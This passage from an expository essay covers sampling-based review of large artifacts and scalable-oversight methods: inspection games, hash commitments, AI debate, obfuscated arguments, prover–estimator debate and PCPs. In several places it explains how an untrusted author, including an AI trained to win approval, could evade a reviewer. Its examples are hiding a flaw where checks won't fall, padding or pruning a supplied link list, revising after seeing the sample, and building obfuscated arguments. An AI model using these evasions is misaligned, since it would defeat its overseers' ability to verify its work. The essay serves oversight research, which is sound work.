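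However, the known proofs allow δ to be extremely small. In the best bound, which Jacob Fox proved in 2011, 1/δ is a tower of powers of two (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. A tower of five twos has nearly 20,000 digits. The true value of 1/δ may be much smaller, although it must grow faster than any fixed power of 1/ε. For any codebase that could exist, the simple argument gives a smaller sample size than the proven version of the lemma.

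## What if someone chooses where the flaw lies?

So far, the flaw's location has been random. But a contractor hiding a back door in a codebase would put it where the reviewer is least likely to look, and an AI system trained to win approval might do the same. Suppose the author knows the reviewer's sampling plan but not which pairs the reviewer will draw. The best detection power the reviewer can then guarantee is b/N, or one in 999 in the running example.

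### Why no plan guarantees more than b/N

Every sampling plan gives each pair some probability of being in the sample. The reviewer checks at most b pairs, so these probabilities add up to at most b. With N pairs in total, at least one has a probability of b/N or less, and the author can put the flaw there. If the reviewer samples b pairs uniformly at random, every pair has probability b/N, so the author gains nothing by choosing where the flaw goes.

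The reviewer gains nothing by changing the plan during the review if a clean check gives no information about other pairs. Every result is clean until the flaw turns up, so the reviewer could have written down the same sequence of checks in advance. The author can also limit the reviewer's chance of finding the flaw to b/N without knowing the plan, by choosing the flawed pair at random.

With imperfect recall the guarantee is σb/N, and the author can lower σ as well by choosing a flaw that is hard to notice.

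The gain from links therefore depends entirely on knowing where flaws tend to fall. A link share of 60% describes accidents. An author who knows that the reviewer checks only links can use any of the 496,500 unlinked pairs, which makes the link share zero. (The guarantees for concurrent programs and for ε-far artifacts already allow for the worst placement, so a hostile author doesn't weaken them.)

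Joint reading raises the guarantee because the limit depends on the number of pairs compared, not the hours spent. Ten batches of 100 cover 49,500 pairs, so if the reviewer divides the work at random, a perfect reader has a 9.9% chance of finding the flaw wherever the author puts it. Grouping the batches by subsystem removes this protection, since the author can put the two halves of the flaw in different subsystems. The plan with 132 overlapping batches needs no randomness because every pair appears together in at least one batch.

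### Splitting the budget

A reviewer worried about both accidents and sabotage might use half the checks on links and half on pairs drawn from the whole artifact. The table compares this split with using all the checks on one or the other, assuming 500 checks and a perfect reader.

| Plan | Power against an accidental flaw (q = 0.6) | Power against an author who knows the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 500 links | 10% | 0% |
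| 250 links, 250 from all pairs | 5% | 0.05% |
| 500 from all pairs | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The split halves the chance of catching an accidental flaw and gives only a one in 1,998 chance of catching a deliberate one. The reviewer has the best overall chance of finding the flaw by checking only links, unless the flaw is at least 99% likely to be deliberate. A one in 1,998 risk of being caught would hardly deter a saboteur, so the split does little more to discourage sabotage than a plan that checks only links.

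With a large budget, the reviewer can guard against both deliberate and accidental flaws. If the reviewer has 250,000 checks and covers all 3,000 links first, the guarantee against deliberate flaws falls only from 50.1% to 49.7%, and the power against accidental flaws rises from 50% to 80%.

### Inspection games

Game theorists study such contests as *inspection games*. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) defines these as games in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is meeting legal obligations that they have an incentive to violate. According to *Inspection games* by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), the field began with arms control in the 1960s and has spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

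*Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024) considers an attacker who can strike several locations. The expected number of undetected attacks is the sum, over all locations, of the probability that the attacker strikes there and the inspector misses it. So with a single flaw, only a sampling plan's probability of checking each pair matters. The proof of the b/N limit relies on the same fact.

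An inspector may also have to decide how to divide hours among several suspects. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) summarises an earlier result: if each extra hour of inspection adds more detection power than the last, the inspector should spend all the hours on one suspect, chosen at random. If each extra hour adds less, the inspector should spread the hours over all of them.

Suppose an opponent has hidden one flawed pair in one of ten artifacts of 1,000 units each, and a perfect reader has time to read 1,000 units together. Reading 100 units of each artifact finds the flaw 0.99% of the time, while reading one whole artifact at random finds it 10% of the time. Link checks work better when spread out, because a single artifact has too few links to use them all. If the flaw is an accident, 600 link checks in each artifact find it 12% of the time, while 6,000 checks in a single artifact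 find it only 6% of the time.

### When the draw happens and who supplies the links

The guarantee of b/N holds only if the reviewer draws the sample after the author can no longer change the artifact. An author who sees the 500 pairs first can put the flaw in any of the other 499,000, and the power drops to zero. In Melvin Dresher's inspection game, the inspector spreads a few visits over a larger number of periods. The violator can count the visits and, once the inspector has used them all, commit a violation without being caught. An author who delivers a novel chapter by chapter during the review has a similar advantage. So does one who revises a rejected artifact, unless the reviewer draws a new sample.

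A simple safeguard is to make the author submit a hash of the artifact before the draw. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the whole text, and in practice nobody can change the text without changing the hash. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a similar device in a protocol that lets a weak verifier check a long computation by a powerful but untrusted AI system. The system must send checksums of its intermediate results at the start. Otherwise, it could wait to see which results the verifier asked about and then choose a version that made those look right.

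To gain anything from links, the reviewer also needs a link graph that the author hasn't tampered with. An author who supplies the list can omit the link with the flaw, and checking all 3,000 listed links will then miss it. The author can also leave the flawed link on the list and add 27,000 harmless ones, which cuts the chance that 500 checks find the flaw from 16.7% to 1.7%. Extracting the links with a program is safer, but an author who knows which links the program misses can hide the flaw in one of them, for instance by loading a class whose name is stored in a variable.

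The list of units needs the same care. If the author leaves one file off the list, no sample can include any of the 999 pairs that contain it, so even sampling the listed pairs with equal probability cannot find a flaw in those 999.

### A second AI system with a reason to find the flaw

In *AI debate*, the reviewer gets help from an opponent of the author. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge who is weaker than either. The debaters take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If a work is too large for the judge to read, the debaters can show the judge small parts of it, provided they can't fake those parts.

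An opponent who knows the flawed pair can name it, which replaces the search with a single check. Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea on images of handwritten digits, with a program as the judge. The program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the six pixels it received.

The opponent can also narrow down the flaw's location over several rounds instead of naming the pair at once. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the prime numbers below some large number. Alice, the first debater, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob, her opponent, says which. They keep halving the disputed range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. If Alice claims that none of the 499,500 pairs is flawed, 19 such rounds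 narrow the dispute to one pair.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

### When the opponent can't find the flaw either

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem in debates where people acted as the debaters and judges. On physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither knew where the mistake was. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated argument* problem.

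Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of smaller primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater can prove that a factor exists, because there are fast tests for whether a number is prime. But to say which half is wrong, the honest debater would need to know roughly where the factor lies, and nobody has a practical method for finding it. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones.

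An opponent who has to guess which half is wrong in each of 19 rounds reaches a lone flaw in one of every 524,288 debates, on average. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, calculate that the chance is 1/q^d for d rounds with q subclaims each (q here is not the link share). When the opponent has to guess, debate is no better than checking random pairs.

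The judge is in much the same position as a reviewer with 500 clean checks. Every step the judge examines in an honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. Such an argument is either small enough to search or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn its conclusion.

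A random audit can therefore settle some disputes about a whole artifact. Suppose Alice says that the two files use the same date format in 90% of links, and Bob says 60%. Checking about 50 randomly chosen links will nearly always show who is closer. If 500 random checks find no flaws, that is good evidence against a claim that 1% of the pairs are flawed, wherever the author might have put the flaws, but almost no evidence about whether a single pair is flawed.

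Chen and colleagues make the same distinction for computations that rely on many human judgments. They call a computation *robust* if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgments are wrong, and they show that a verifier can check the result of a robust computation by examining a sample of the judgments. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for all computations. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the verifier would have to check them all. "No pair is flawed" is such a result, because a single wrong judgment among 499,500 can make it false.

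Obfuscation is less of a threat when the opponent can compare everything. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by making the debaters write out the complete argument. In the running case, Alice would list a verdict for each of the 499,500 pairs, and Bob would repeat the comparisons and point to any verdict he disputed. The human would judge one pair. This is practical for machines if Bob recognises the flaw when he sees it. For flaws that involve three units, he would have to check 166 million triples.

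### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover–estimator debate*, a protocol in which Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only states how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with smaller subclaims until a human judges the last one. Alice earns points for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and the points depend on how large the errors are.

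Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice pursues is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his estimate is off by at most about one point. Alice earns very little because she can't show where Bob is badly wrong.

The drawback is that Alice can also lose when she is right. An honest Alice is sure of an advantage only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of published studies. Even if a sixth of all studies had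 critical flaws, the majority would stand. In this example, ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

Protection against a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability, but Bob must have more computing power than Alice. The amount he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to be small. The results hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The July 2026 version corrects a mistake in the original definition of stability that had led to an error in the main theorem.

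The claim that an artifact has no flawed pairs is as unstable as possible. Suppose Alice divides the pairs into q groups and claims that each group is free of flaws. If each subclaim is false with probability ε, the whole claim can be false with probability up to qε, so ρ equals q. The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows as ρ^d, which here is q^d, the same as for random guessing. With two groups per round and 19 rounds, that is about half a million. Prover–estimator debate can therefore stop Alice from gaining from an obfuscated claim of perfect consistency, but it doesn't give her an efficient way to prove a true one, at least when the pairs are divided this way.

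### Rewriting the work so that errors spread

*Probabilistically checkable proofs* take the opposite approach by having the author rewrite the work so that any error affects a constant share of the places a reviewer might check. A small random sample is then enough to find it.

Encoding data as a polynomial can spread one error across almost every point a checker might sample. Suppose two people each have a list of 1,000 whole numbers, all below 100,003, and want to know whether the lists are identical. If the lists differ in one place, comparing one random entry has a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Instead, each person can use their numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluate it at the same random point from 0 to 100,002, and compare the remainders after division by 100,003. Because 100,003 is prime, two different polynomials of this length agree at no more than 999 of the 100,003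 points, so this single comparison reveals the difference at least 99% of the time.

Formal proofs normally have the same weakness as the original lists. A computer scientist can translate a mathematical claim into a long list of small conditions that a correct proof must satisfy. But *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* explains that even if the claim is false, a dishonest author can always satisfy all but one of the conditions. A reviewer who checks only a sample of them will probably miss the one that fails.

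The *PCP theorem* removes this weakness. For any claim whose proof a computer could check in a reasonable time, it provides a list of conditions on a rewritten proof. If the claim is false, at least a fixed fraction of these conditions fail, whatever the author writes. If that fraction were 1%, 300 randomly chosen conditions would expose a false claim 95% of the time, whether the list had a thousand conditions or a billion. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* states that the reviewer needs to look at only a constant number of places in the rewritten proof. As with any sample, the author must commit to the proof before the reviewer chooses where to look.

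Nobody can yet do this for a novel or a hospital plan. The rewriting requires exact rules for what counts as an error, but a human reader decides whether two scenes contradict each other. Theorists model such a reader as a black box that answers questions without revealing how. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that the PCP theorem is false for computations that can use a black box. Part of the difficulty is that rewriting with polynomials would require the reader's verdict at points that correspond to no actual pair of scenes.

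Chen and colleagues show that a verifier needs only one question if the black box behaves like a suitably simple polynomial, and any database can be extended to behave this way. But for a novel, someone would first have to fill the database with a verdict on every pair of scenes, which is the work the reviewer was trying to avoid.

People can write exact rules for parts of a plan or a codebase, as with the table of floors, days and power needs for the hospital plan. But an ordinary program can compare all 499,500 pairs in such a table of 1,000 steps within seconds, so a probabilistically checkable proof would be unnecessary.
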